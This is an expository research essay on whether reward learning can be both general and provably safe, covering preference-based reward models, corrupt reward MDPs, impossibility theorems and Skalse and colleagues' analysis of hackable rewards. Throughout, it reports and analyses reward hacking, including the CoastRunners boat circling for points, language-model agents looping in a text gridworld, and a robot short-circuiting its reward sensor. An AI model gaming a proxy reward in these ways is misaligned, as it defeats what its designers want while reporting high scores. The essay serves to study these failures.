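# Can a Reward Learning Method Be Both Fully General and Provably Safe?

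## Reward learning and what a safety guarantee must say

Reward learning is a type of machine learning that infers what people want from their feedback or behaviour, then trains an agent to pursue it. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as they can. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs someone to specify the reward as a formula. This is easy for a board game but hard for a task like scrambling an egg, where a person can recognise good work without knowing how to define it mathematically.

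The inferred reward is only an estimate, though, and an agent trained hard on it may score well while doing badly by what people wanted. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees, theorems that limit the loss in advance. Ideally, such a theorem would be general, covering any environment, any kind of feedback and any training algorithm, and would also ensure that the loss is small. Whether one method can be both general and safe depends a good deal on how those terms are defined mathematically.

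### Fitting a reward, then training on it

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a well-known version of the procedure. An agent acts in a simulated world. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model gives a number to each observation and action, and a training algorithm adjusts the network until its totals for the clips predict the person's choices. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, to collect as much predicted reward as possible. In this system the reward model and the policy were trained at the same time, so the person kept seeing new clips as the agent improved.

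The fitting step rests on a formula for how people choose. If r̂(A) is the predicted reward summed over clip A, and r̂(B) the same for clip B, then

P(person prefers A) = exp r̂(A) / (exp r̂(A) + exp r̂(B)).

If A leads by 1 in summed reward, the person picks A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by 3, about 95%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, their agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

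Besides comparing clips, a person can demonstrate the task or give a clip a score, which is one of the feedback types that *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models most of these kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options. It assumes that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with the option's true reward multiplied by β, a number that represents how rational the person is. For a comparison, the options are the two clips; for a demonstration, they are all the behaviours the person could have shown. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have left it running, and it is evidence that what the robot was about to do had low reward.

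Learning a reward from preferences requires a formula for how preferences arise from reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that without one, the loss minimised in the fitting step is undefined. The method therefore depends on an assumption about people from its first step, before any training of the agent.

### Return as an inner product

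The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, a starting distribution, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

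J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t.

It helps to separate what a policy does from how much anyone likes it. The occupancy measure d(s, a) records how often the policy takes action a in state s, counting a visit at step t as γᵗ of a visit. With γ below 1, its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ). Now the expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of the probability of being at that pair times R(s, a). Multiply by γᵗ, add up over all steps, swap the order of the two sums, and the result is

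J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · d(s, a).

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write this as the inner product of two lists of numbers. The reward function determines one list, and the policy and environment together determine the other.

Reward learning involves two reward functions. The true reward expresses what the designers want, and the learner never has full access to it. The agent trains on the proxy reward, which is either learned or hand-written. A policy's proxy return and true return are computed from the same occupancy measure d(s, a), so the gap between them is the sum of the proxy's errors, each weighted by d(s, a). An error at a state-action pair that the policy never visits adds nothing to the gap. It starts to contribute when training moves the policy there, and training moves the policy towards pairs where the proxy is high, including those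 where it is too high.

Regret, the standard measure of the damage, is the true return of the best policy minus that of the policy the method produced.

### The boat that went in circles

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt and colleagues (2017), adds that the agent lost every race.

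Researchers call this reward hacking: optimising the proxy in a way that lowers the true return. (Exact definitions differ.)

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small version of the race in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The track is a square of eight cells around a wall, with an arrow tile in the middle of each side. Entering an arrow tile clockwise adds 3 to the reward, and every step subtracts 1. The designers want the boat to go round, so the true score is clockwise moves minus counter-clockwise ones. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives a layout in which the boat starts in a corner, next to an arrow.

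A boat that laps the track enters an arrow tile on its first move, for a net reward of +2, then moves to the next corner for −1, then enters the next arrow tile for +2, and so on. A boat that repeatedly steps onto the first arrow tile and back off also collects +2, −1, +2, −1. The two reward sequences are identical, so both boats have the same discounted return whatever the discount factor. The figures below use γ = 0.9, the value in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026).

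| Policy | Proxy return | True return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap the track | 5.79 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Step on and off one arrow | 5.79 | 0.53 | 9.47 |

The true return of the second policy is slightly above zero only because the forward move comes first and discounting shrinks the backward one. The occupancy measures explain the tie. The looping boat has an occupancy of 5.26 on one forward move and 4.74 on one backward move. The lapping boat spreads the same 5.26 over four moves onto arrows, and the same 4.74 over four moves off them. Both patterns earn the same proxy return, and no policy can earn more. An optimiser could therefore reach the exact maximum of the proxy with a true return close to zero.

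Language models fall into the same loop. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworld into text, with 50-step episodes, and trained open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. At the two largest sizes, the visible reward settled at about +22 and the hidden score near 0, whereas steady lapping would give a hidden score of about +50. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, since the models settle on the loop before trying a lap. That may be true, but better exploration alone would probably not have fixed the problem. By the arithmetic above, 50 steps can yield at most +25 of visible reward by any route, including laps, so a model that found a lap would have gained very little visible reward by repeating it instead of the loop. One larger model with no training on the task did complete laps, with a hidden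 score of 48.4 and a visible reward of 24.1, barely more than the loop earns.

The game's makers wrote the CoastRunners score by hand, and OpenAI's post suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. But rewards learned from people can fail in the same way. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys. They explain that the occupancy measure shifted during training and that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, as one would expect from the inner product.

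### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee against this sort of thing has to cover cases that nobody has tried yet. Let C be a class of pairs, each made of an environment and a true reward. The method receives data from one member of C, without being told which, and returns a policy. A worst-case guarantee then takes this form:

for every environment and true reward in C, the method's regret is at most ε.

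"General" means that C is large, and "safe" means that ε is small. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* similarly defines worst-case regret over a class as the largest gap between the agent's performance and that of a policy that knows from the start which member it faces. Adding members to C can raise this maximum but never lower it, so greater generality can make safety harder to guarantee, though sometimes only slightly. Impossibility theorems rule out a small ε when C places no restrictions on how feedback relates to true reward.

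The size of ε means little unless we know the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles every regret. In the small boat race with γ = 0.9, true returns range from −10, for a boat that always goes backwards, to +10, so a guarantee that regret will not exceed 20 holds for every policy. A useful ε has to be well below the full range of returns.

Because data are partly random, most theorems include a probability. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) require that an algorithm return an undesirable solution with probability at most δ, where the user supplies the measure of what is undesirable. This is a guarantee rather than a test result because it applies to the algorithm before the data arrive. They acknowledge that their framework does not address bad behaviour the user never considered. Reward learning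 is harder because its measure of what is undesirable is regret under the true reward. Nobody can compute that regret, so a theorem can bound it only by making assumptions about how the data relate to the true reward.

### Why safety needs a usefulness clause

Small regret is a demanding requirement because it means performing nearly as well as the best possible policy. Many safety results guarantee only that the new policy will do no worse than a reference policy, a trusted way of acting such as a hospital's current treatment rule. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) define "safe" this way in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*.

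A method can meet that standard trivially by discarding its data and returning the reference policy. It will never do worse than the reference policy, in any environment or under any true reward, and it needs no assumptions. This makes it completely general and safe, but also useless, because it never improves on the reference policy and has the same regret.

So the guarantee needs a second clause about improvement. Petrik and colleagues look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the reference policy across all environments consistent with the data. The reference policy is always an option, with an improvement of zero. They assume that the true reward is known and only the transition probabilities are uncertain. They show that the solution's regret is at most the smaller of the reference policy's regret and a second bound, which shrinks to zero as the errors in the estimated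 transition probabilities shrink. The first bound is the safety clause. The second is the usefulness clause, without which the lazy method would satisfy the theorem.

The two clauses can trade off within a single method. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes an algorithm that copies the reference policy's probabilities for state-action pairs that appear fewer than N times in the data, and optimises elsewhere. If N is larger than the whole dataset, the algorithm copies everything and becomes the lazy method. Lowering N gives the algorithm more room to improve on the reference policy but makes it rely on estimates from fewer samples.

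Good experiments also measure the two separately. Thomas and colleagues simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. Over 200 trials, their algorithm never chose a treatment rule that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. The lazy method would also have avoided this, but it could not have improved the treatment, as their algorithm did with three to six months of data. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) prove separate capability and safety theorems for an agent that learns to perform about as well as the best of a set of trusted mentors.

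### Where assumptions can enter

A method that is guaranteed to beat its reference policy must assume something about the environment, the link between feedback and true reward, or the optimiser.

Assumptions about the environment restrict which worlds belong to C. Everitt and colleagues define an "easy" environment as one that has no traps, lets the agent stay where it is, and gives a reasonable reward in most states. They concede that the first two conditions typically fail outside toy problems. Ebtekar and Cohen allow a much more general environment, in which the next observation can depend on the entire history, but the true environment must still be among the models to which their agent gives some weight.

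The link between feedback and true reward covers how people produce their answers, what form the true reward can take, and which parts of the environment the data reach. Examples include the exponential choice formula of Jeon and colleagues and a condition in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* under which the observed reward is correct in certain known states and wrong in at most a fixed number of the others. Everitt and colleagues set aside a more natural-looking condition, that observed and true reward differ only slightly everywhere, because all their motivating examples violate it. In one of those examples, the boat in the lagoon received a high observed reward but almost no true reward.

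The optimiser is different because designers build it themselves and can make an assumption about it true. For example, they can have the agent pick at random among options that look good enough, instead of always taking the one that looks best. Everitt and colleagues show that this limits the damage when states with high true reward greatly outnumber the corrupt ones. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path that training takes. They call this choice conservative and defend it by arguing that the behaviour of deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood. Without such an assumption, a proxy is acceptable only if no change of policy, large or small, can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

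## The case that no assumption-free method can be safe

A method that assumes nothing about how feedback relates to true reward has to work for every possible relationship, including those that make the feedback worthless. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* contains a short proof that no policy can keep regret small in every case.

Everitt and colleagues wanted one description for several failures that look quite different. The boat in the lagoon had a badly chosen score. A house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it read the maximum. A more capable agent might take control of its reward signal, and an agent that learns by watching a supervisor might misread what the supervisor is doing. In all these cases the reward the agent observes is wrong in a consistent way, so collecting more data does not average out the error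 as it would random noise.

### Corrupt reward MDPs

A corrupt reward MDP is an MDP with one extra part, a corruption function C. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. It observes instead

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where C_s is the rule that turns true reward into observed reward in state s. In the shower, C_s turns every true reward into 1. In a room where the sensor works, C_s leaves the true reward as it is. Rewards here depend on the state alone, which makes little formal difference, and the agent's score is its total true reward over t steps, without discounting.

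Here, a world is one combination of transitions, true reward and corruption function. Everitt and colleagues make the problem easier for the agent by assuming that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption in a given state never changes, but their negative results still hold.

### Opposite rewards, identical observations

Suppose the robot spends each of 100 steps either in the shower or in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. Its sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. The sensor may be right, in which case people want the robot in the shower. It could also be wrong in both rooms, because people want cakes, the shower short-circuits the sensor, and some other fault keeps it from registering the reward for baking. The robot's regret depends on how it divides its time.

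| Steps in the shower | Regret if the sensor is right | Regret if the sensor is wrong | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The two regrets always add up to 100, so the larger one is never below 50. A robot that trusts its sensor risks a regret of 100, and so does a robot that does the opposite of what the sensor indicates. Tossing a coin at each step brings the expected regret down to 50 in both worlds, and no other strategy can guarantee less. More time would not help, since the sensor readings are always the same in both worlds.

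The No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues generalises this. Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and let the class contain every true reward function and every corruption function on those values. Then for any policy, any starting state and any number of steps,

worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

To prove it, take any world μ in the class and build its mirror image μ⁻. The mirror world has the same states, actions and transitions, but its true reward in state s is 1 − Ṙ(s). Its corruption function reverses that flip before applying the old rule: C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The class contains all functions, so it contains these. In the mirror world the agent therefore observes

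C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

which is exactly what it observes in μ.

A policy chooses actions based on what it has observed, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. At each step, its true rewards in μ and μ⁻ add up to 1. If its expected total reward over t steps is G in μ, it is therefore t − G in μ⁻.

Now let M be the highest total that any policy can collect in μ, and m the lowest. Whatever collects the least in μ collects the most in the mirror world, so the highest total there is t − m. The policy's two regrets are

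in μ: M − G,

in μ⁻: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

Their sum is M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in μ. The theorem follows if we choose μ to be the world where M − m is largest.

The same sum implies that, with a class this large, a method that never does worse than its reference policy never does better either. Suppose a method collects 10 more than its reference policy in μ. The method's totals in μ and μ⁻ must add up to t, and so must the reference policy's. The method therefore collects 10 less than the reference policy in μ⁻. This makes the lazy method, which throws its data away, as good as any other safe method.

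The theorem leaves room for safety only where the maximum regret is small, because it bounds regret by a fraction of that maximum. If an agent's actions hardly affect which states it visits, no policy can lose much. But that is an assumption about the environment, and an agent with so little influence isn't much use.

### When at most two states are corrupt

The size of the class might explain all this, so Everitt and colleagues next add assumptions that help the agent. They allow only a few corrupt states, all outside a known safe set, and they make the environment easy. In particular, high rewards are common among the "risky" states, those outside the safe set. At least half of these states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least three quarters have 1/4 or more, and so on. This condition excludes worlds in which the only worthwhile reward is in a corrupt state that looks worthless,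 where no agent could be expected to find it.

They then consider two Bayesian agents, which start with a probability for each world in the class and update these probabilities based on what they observe. One maximises expected observed reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The other treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. If this agent came to believe that the shower was probably faulty, it would stay out. This seems like the right design, and one would expect it to do well when so few states are corrupt.

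It can do as badly as the ordinary agent. For any number n > 1 of risky states, Everitt and colleagues construct a class that meets all these conditions and in which both agents have a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n per step.

Suppose there are ten risky states, each reachable from any other in one move. The agent visits them all and observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. It then has nothing more to learn, so it settles in the state with the highest expected true reward. Suppose this is the state with the reading of 1.0. The class also contains a world in which that state's true reward is 0.1, the state with the reading of 0.1 has a true reward of 1, and the other eight readings are correct. Only two states are corrupt in this world, and high rewards are just as common as in the world where every reading is correct. The agent cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it stays where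 it is and collects 0.1 per step instead of 1, a regret of 0.9 per step for ever. With a hundred states and rewards spaced evenly from 0.01 to 1, the regret would be 0.99 per step.

The construction works against any state the agent prefers. If a more suspicious agent distrusts a perfect reading and settles for the state that reads 0.9, the class contains another world in which that state is the bad one. The construction fails only if the agent's starting probabilities are so even that it never favors any state, and almost no choice of probabilities is that even.

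The agent can reason well and still fail. It does as well as possible on average, given the probabilities it started with, but it has no worst-case guarantee, and the world in which it fails may be one that it rightly thought improbable. The result also doesn't cover every agent. Under the same conditions, an agent that picks at random among states with high readings has a much better bound, and an agent that can check a state's reward from somewhere else may learn the true reward outright.

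Everitt and colleagues illustrated the ordinary agent's failure on a small grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns how much reward each action leads to, for a million steps. It ended with an average observed reward of about 0.92 and an average true reward between 0.01 and 0.03. Going from one goal tile to four made practically no difference, because the corrupt tile still had the highest observed reward.

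### Every reward fits every behaviour

A broken sensor might seem a poor model of a person. Why not watch what people do, and work out the reward from that? This is inverse reinforcement learning, and it runs into the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things: a reward function R, and a planner p that turns rewards into policies. The planner holds all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. The observed policy π is the result of applying one to the other:

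p(R) = π.

The learner has to recover the person's reward function, R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the person's policy, π, which describes what the person would do in every state, so further observation adds nothing.

They then prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner maps R to π. The proof uses the planner p that returns π whatever reward function it is given, so p(R) = π. Therefore, even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function unless one also knows something about their planner.

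Researchers already knew of two other, milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the person's preferences also stay the same. Several rewards may also explain good behaviour in one environment, but watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments distinguishes them. Watching an irrational person in more environments need not help, because the model of their planner can be adjusted to fit whatever they do.

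In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker and has a hand that Bob can beat only with one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, either of which ends the hand, and she calls. She may want money and judge from the odds that Bob is unlikely to have that pair, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a lot and take his confidence to mean that he has it. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but each explains the call equally well when combined with a different assumption about how Alice judges Bob's cards.

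In practice we could watch Alice play other hands, such as ones where she knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this already assumes a great deal about how people think. They also consider looking inside Alice's head. If the calculation that leads to her call uses the cards and the odds, she is after money, and if it uses Bob's manner, she is after Bob. But someone would have to establish which parts of a brain represent cards and which represent Bob's manner, and behaviour alone does not settle that.

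For regret, Armstrong and Mindermann use the No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues. The planner replaces the corruption function, since both turn the true reward into something the learner can observe, by an unknown rule. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, complained in a published review that the theorem was not new, and considered the paper's real contribution to be its treatment of simplicity.

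### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations of human behaviour isn't enough to rule out implausible ones, such as a planner that ignores its input. This preference is the standard scientific way to reject implausible explanations, and it is often enough to escape other No Free Lunch theorems.

They measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They then give three pairs that fit any policy π.

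| Planner | Reward | The person, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and acts as they act |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails |

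All these accounts are useless to a machine meant to help people. If the reward is zero everywhere, every action is equally good. If people want exactly what they already do, the machine should preserve all their mistakes. And if they want to avoid what they do, it should try to stop them.

Yet the three degenerate pairs are all close to the minimum length for a pair that fits π. Any pair that fits π can generate π by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each degenerate pair consists of π and a few extra lines of code. If the simplest pair that fits takes a million bits, and the extra lines add at most 200, then none of the degenerate pairs needs more than 1,000,200 bits.

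The reversed reward is more troubling because it could lead a machine to work against people rather than just fail to help them. Let p and R be the planner and reward that we would endorse as a fair account of someone, and let −p be the planner that flips the sign of its reward and then does what p would do. Given −R, −p flips the sign back and produces p(R), the observed policy. So the person may want certain things and pursue them imperfectly, or want the opposite and pursue it perversely. The programs for these two accounts differ only by two minus signs, so they are almost the same length.

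These arguments depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the fair account of human wants is the one-character program "0" and every other account is enormously long, so that choosing the simplest account would give the right answer. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the degenerate and reversed pairs add at most c bits, for some c that "we feel is intuitively low enough". This seems fair, since these operations, such as flipping a sign or searching for a maximum, take a line or two in ordinary languages, but it still relies on intuition. The NeurIPS reviewer of the submitted version objected that a large constant would make the result unimpressive, because the number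 of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with it.

The argument that a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong answer has a larger gap. Besides simple degenerate pairs, it requires a fair account that is more complex than they are, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. Their evidence is that human bias is intricate. For instance, people will pay different amounts for the same goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A fair account would have to specify the effect's strength in every case. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people, and within one person from one occasion to the next, and that thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple recipe.

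All that makes it likely that the fair account is long, but it doesn't show that the account is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might use something like a reward and a planner. In that case the fair account could be the simplest pair, and each degenerate pair would be slightly longer because its program would have to contain the fair account to produce π. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so being even ten bits shorter would favour the fair account by about a thousand to one.

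So the paper does not quite prove that simplicity fails. But a guarantee requires a proof that it succeeds, and a change of language could easily eliminate a ten-bit margin. Relying on that margin would mean assuming both that human minds have a certain structure and that the chosen language is the right one for describing them.

Two planner-reward pairs may predict every action a person will ever take and still disagree completely about how to help, so a reward learner's choice between them matters a great deal. The comparison with physics therefore offers little reassurance. The same trick works there, since a "law" could simply list everything that happens, and nobody gives up on simplicity as a result. But physicists who only want predictions don't need to choose between two descriptions that predict the same events, because both serve them equally well.

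Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the zero-reward pair still scores near the minimum because it only has to run π. Counting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and counting only the planner's favours the other two degenerate pairs, whose planners are trivial. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would be easy to build new degenerate pairs that meet this requirement.

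Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People do judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not learn from observation alone. A machine would need some of these assumptions too.

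### Are the worst worlds too absurd to matter?

Nobody believes that people want the reverse of everything they pursue, or that a sensor might follow any rule at all, so it is natural to object that theorems allowing these possibilities have no bearing on real systems. Everitt and colleagues partly agree. They call their No Free Lunch theorem "not surprising", since a class containing every corruption function has no connection between observed and true reward. They see the theorem as a way to make researchers specify that connection.

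This reply seems right. Calling a world absurd assumes something about how feedback relates to true reward, and the theorems show that the agent cannot get that assumption from its feedback, so somebody has to supply it. Once the assumption is explicit, others can ask whether it is true.

The worlds that rule out a good guarantee also need not be as strange as the objection suggests. The proof of the No Free Lunch theorem uses a huge class of worlds only to ensure that it contains one particular pair, and in the robot example an ordinary electrical fault is enough to create such a pair. Suppose the kitchen sensor works and reads 0.5, and the only open question is whether the shower's reading of 1 is real or comes from a short circuit that hides a true reward of 0. Over 100 steps, a robot that spends x of them in the shower has a regret of 50 − x/2 if the reading is real and x/2 if it isn't.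 Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 25, half that of the worst policy. To get a good guarantee, an assumption has to exclude at least one world from every pair that produces the same observations but calls for very different behaviour.

Plausible mistakes about people can be just as damaging. Standard reward learning assumes that a person's judgement of a state reflects the reward in that state, but people often value a state for what it leads to, as they value money. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a small example in which a person judges states this way and the learner treats the judgements as reflecting only the reward in each state. The policy that maximises the learned reward then has a true reward of −1, which the paper classes as severe misalignment. Even slight confusion of means with ends can produce this outcome.

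Explicit assumptions can restore a guarantee, but they may be implausible. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) concerns a person who is still learning a task. It first assumes only that they have "no regret", meaning that their average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero. This is enough to infer which action they prefer in each state, but not, in general, how they rank the others. If the person instead follows the exponential choice formula, one can bound the error in the learned reward by how often they visit each state. But the formula requires them to estimate the values of their actions perfectly, which is odd to assume of someone who is still learning.

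For faulty rewards, one can assume a limit on the total corruption. According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), Wei and colleagues proved in 2022 that if an adversary can alter rewards and transitions by only a limited total amount, regret over K episodes need grow no faster than √K plus that amount. Leaving constants aside, a limit of 100 over 10,000 episodes gives a regret of about 200, or 0.02 per episode. This is a good guarantee against occasional tampering, but it wouldn't help the robot, whose shower short-circuits the sensor in every episode. The total corruption would grow in proportion to K, and so would the regret bound.

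Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that Armstrong and Mindermann had run no experiments with people, and that existing methods perform well enough in practice even though they are not certain to recover the true reward. They may well do so, but that is evidence about typical cases, and their guarantees depend on assumptions of the kind both papers require.

Even an assumption that makes the learned reward correct almost everywhere may not be strong enough to guarantee safety. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a railway junction where an agent sets two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting valued at 0 makes two trains collide. An agent that shares people's values for the other three settings but values the collision at 1.0 will crash the trains if it optimises hard enough.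 Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people's values differ between states and no state has the perfect value of 1, there is a proxy for those values that is wrong about only one state and still leads to such a catastrophe. They do not prove that training would produce that proxy.

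## The case that an almost correct reward is not enough

A designer who accepts that no proxy will be perfect might ask only that raising the proxy return never lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues worked out which proxies have this property. If the agent may choose among all policies, the only useful proxies that have it rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

### Hackable and unhackable rewards

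Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Two policies may still have equal returns under one reward and different returns under the other. A constant reward, which gives every policy the same return, is therefore unhackable with respect to any other reward. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial. It is safe in the same way as the lazy method that discards its data, since it gives the agent no reason to change. Equivalent rewards, which rank all policies in the same order, are at the other extreme. The remaining question is whether two rewards can be unhackable when neither is trivial and they are not equivalent.

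The example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the robot's return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. The table lists the values in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| True values | Proxy values | Policies in opposite order | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone (proxy 1, true 1); bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2) | Yes |
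| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom (proxy 2, true 2.5); kitchen alone (proxy 1, true 3) | Yes |

The first two proxies leave rooms out. Omitting the kitchen is harmless here because one omitted room can at most cancel out one included room, producing a tie. Omitting two rooms is worse because together they are worth more than the attic. The last two proxies include every room but weight them equally. Counting rooms works when any two rooms are worth more than any single room, but fails when the kitchen is worth more than the other two together.

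In the third row, the true returns of the eight possible sets of rooms are 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. The proxy returns, in the same order, are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Skalse and colleagues call this a simplification because the proxy turns some strict rankings into ties, keeps any existing ties, and reverses no rankings. People presumably hope for something like this when they write a short reward for a complicated task.

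### Why linearity leaves nothing in between

Both of the robot's good proxies stop being good if the robot can act at random. Suppose each room has a true value of 1, and the proxy omits the kitchen. The robot starts by cleaning each room with probability 0.5, and training then raises the attic's probability by 0.1 and lowers the kitchen's by 0.2. The proxy return rises by 0.1, but the true return falls by 0.1. The same changes have the same effect from any starting probabilities, as long as the results stay between 0 and 1.

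This works in any finite MDP because return is linear in the occupancy measure. Each policy's occupancy measure can be treated as a point in space. Moving from one point to another changes the return by the inner product of the reward and the movement, whatever the starting point. The movements that leave the return unchanged form a plane through the starting point, with higher returns on one side and lower returns on the other.

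Two rewards give two planes. If the planes cross at an angle, one return rises while the other falls in the wedge between them, and the rewards are hackable if the agent can choose a policy in that wedge. A set of policies is open if it contains, for each of its policies, every policy that can be reached by a small enough change to the action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that these small changes can move the occupancy measure in every direction the environment permits. So if the policies available to the agent include an open set, at least one of them lies in the wedge.

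Two rewards can avoid this only if their planes coincide. If the returns then rise on opposite sides of the shared plane, every gain under one reward is a loss under the other, which makes the pair as hackable as possible. If the returns rise on the same side, they do so everywhere, because the planes tilt the same way at every point. The two rewards then rank all policies identically, however far apart the policies are. Therefore, on any set of policies that contains an open set, two unhackable rewards are equivalent unless at least one of them is trivial. This is the main theorem, and it needs no assumption about the transition probabilities.

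Equivalent rewards can differ. Multiplying every reward by 10 preserves the ranking, and so does potential shaping, in which the designer assigns a bonus to each state, then adds γ times the bonus of the state the agent enters and subtracts the bonus of the state it leaves. These changes may make training easier, but the designer must still include everything that affects how the true reward ranks policies.

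Even rounding a reward can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose three outcomes have true values of 0, 0.6 and 1, and the proxy rounds them to 0, 1 and 1. The proxy never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. But a policy that reaches the best outcome 70% of the time and the worst otherwise has a true return of 0.7, while one that always reaches the middle outcome has a true return of 0.6. Their proxy returns are 0.7 and 1, so the proxy prefers the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a step function that approximates a smooth curve.

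"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" concludes that a narrow reward will be hackable as a proxy for people's broader values if it leaves something out and the system can choose from an open set of policies. This applies to anyone who hopes to give an AI system a narrow task without describing everything else they value.

### Restricting attention to sensible policies

Skalse and colleagues consider two restrictions that should help if the troublesome pairs involve only policies that no competent training algorithm would produce.

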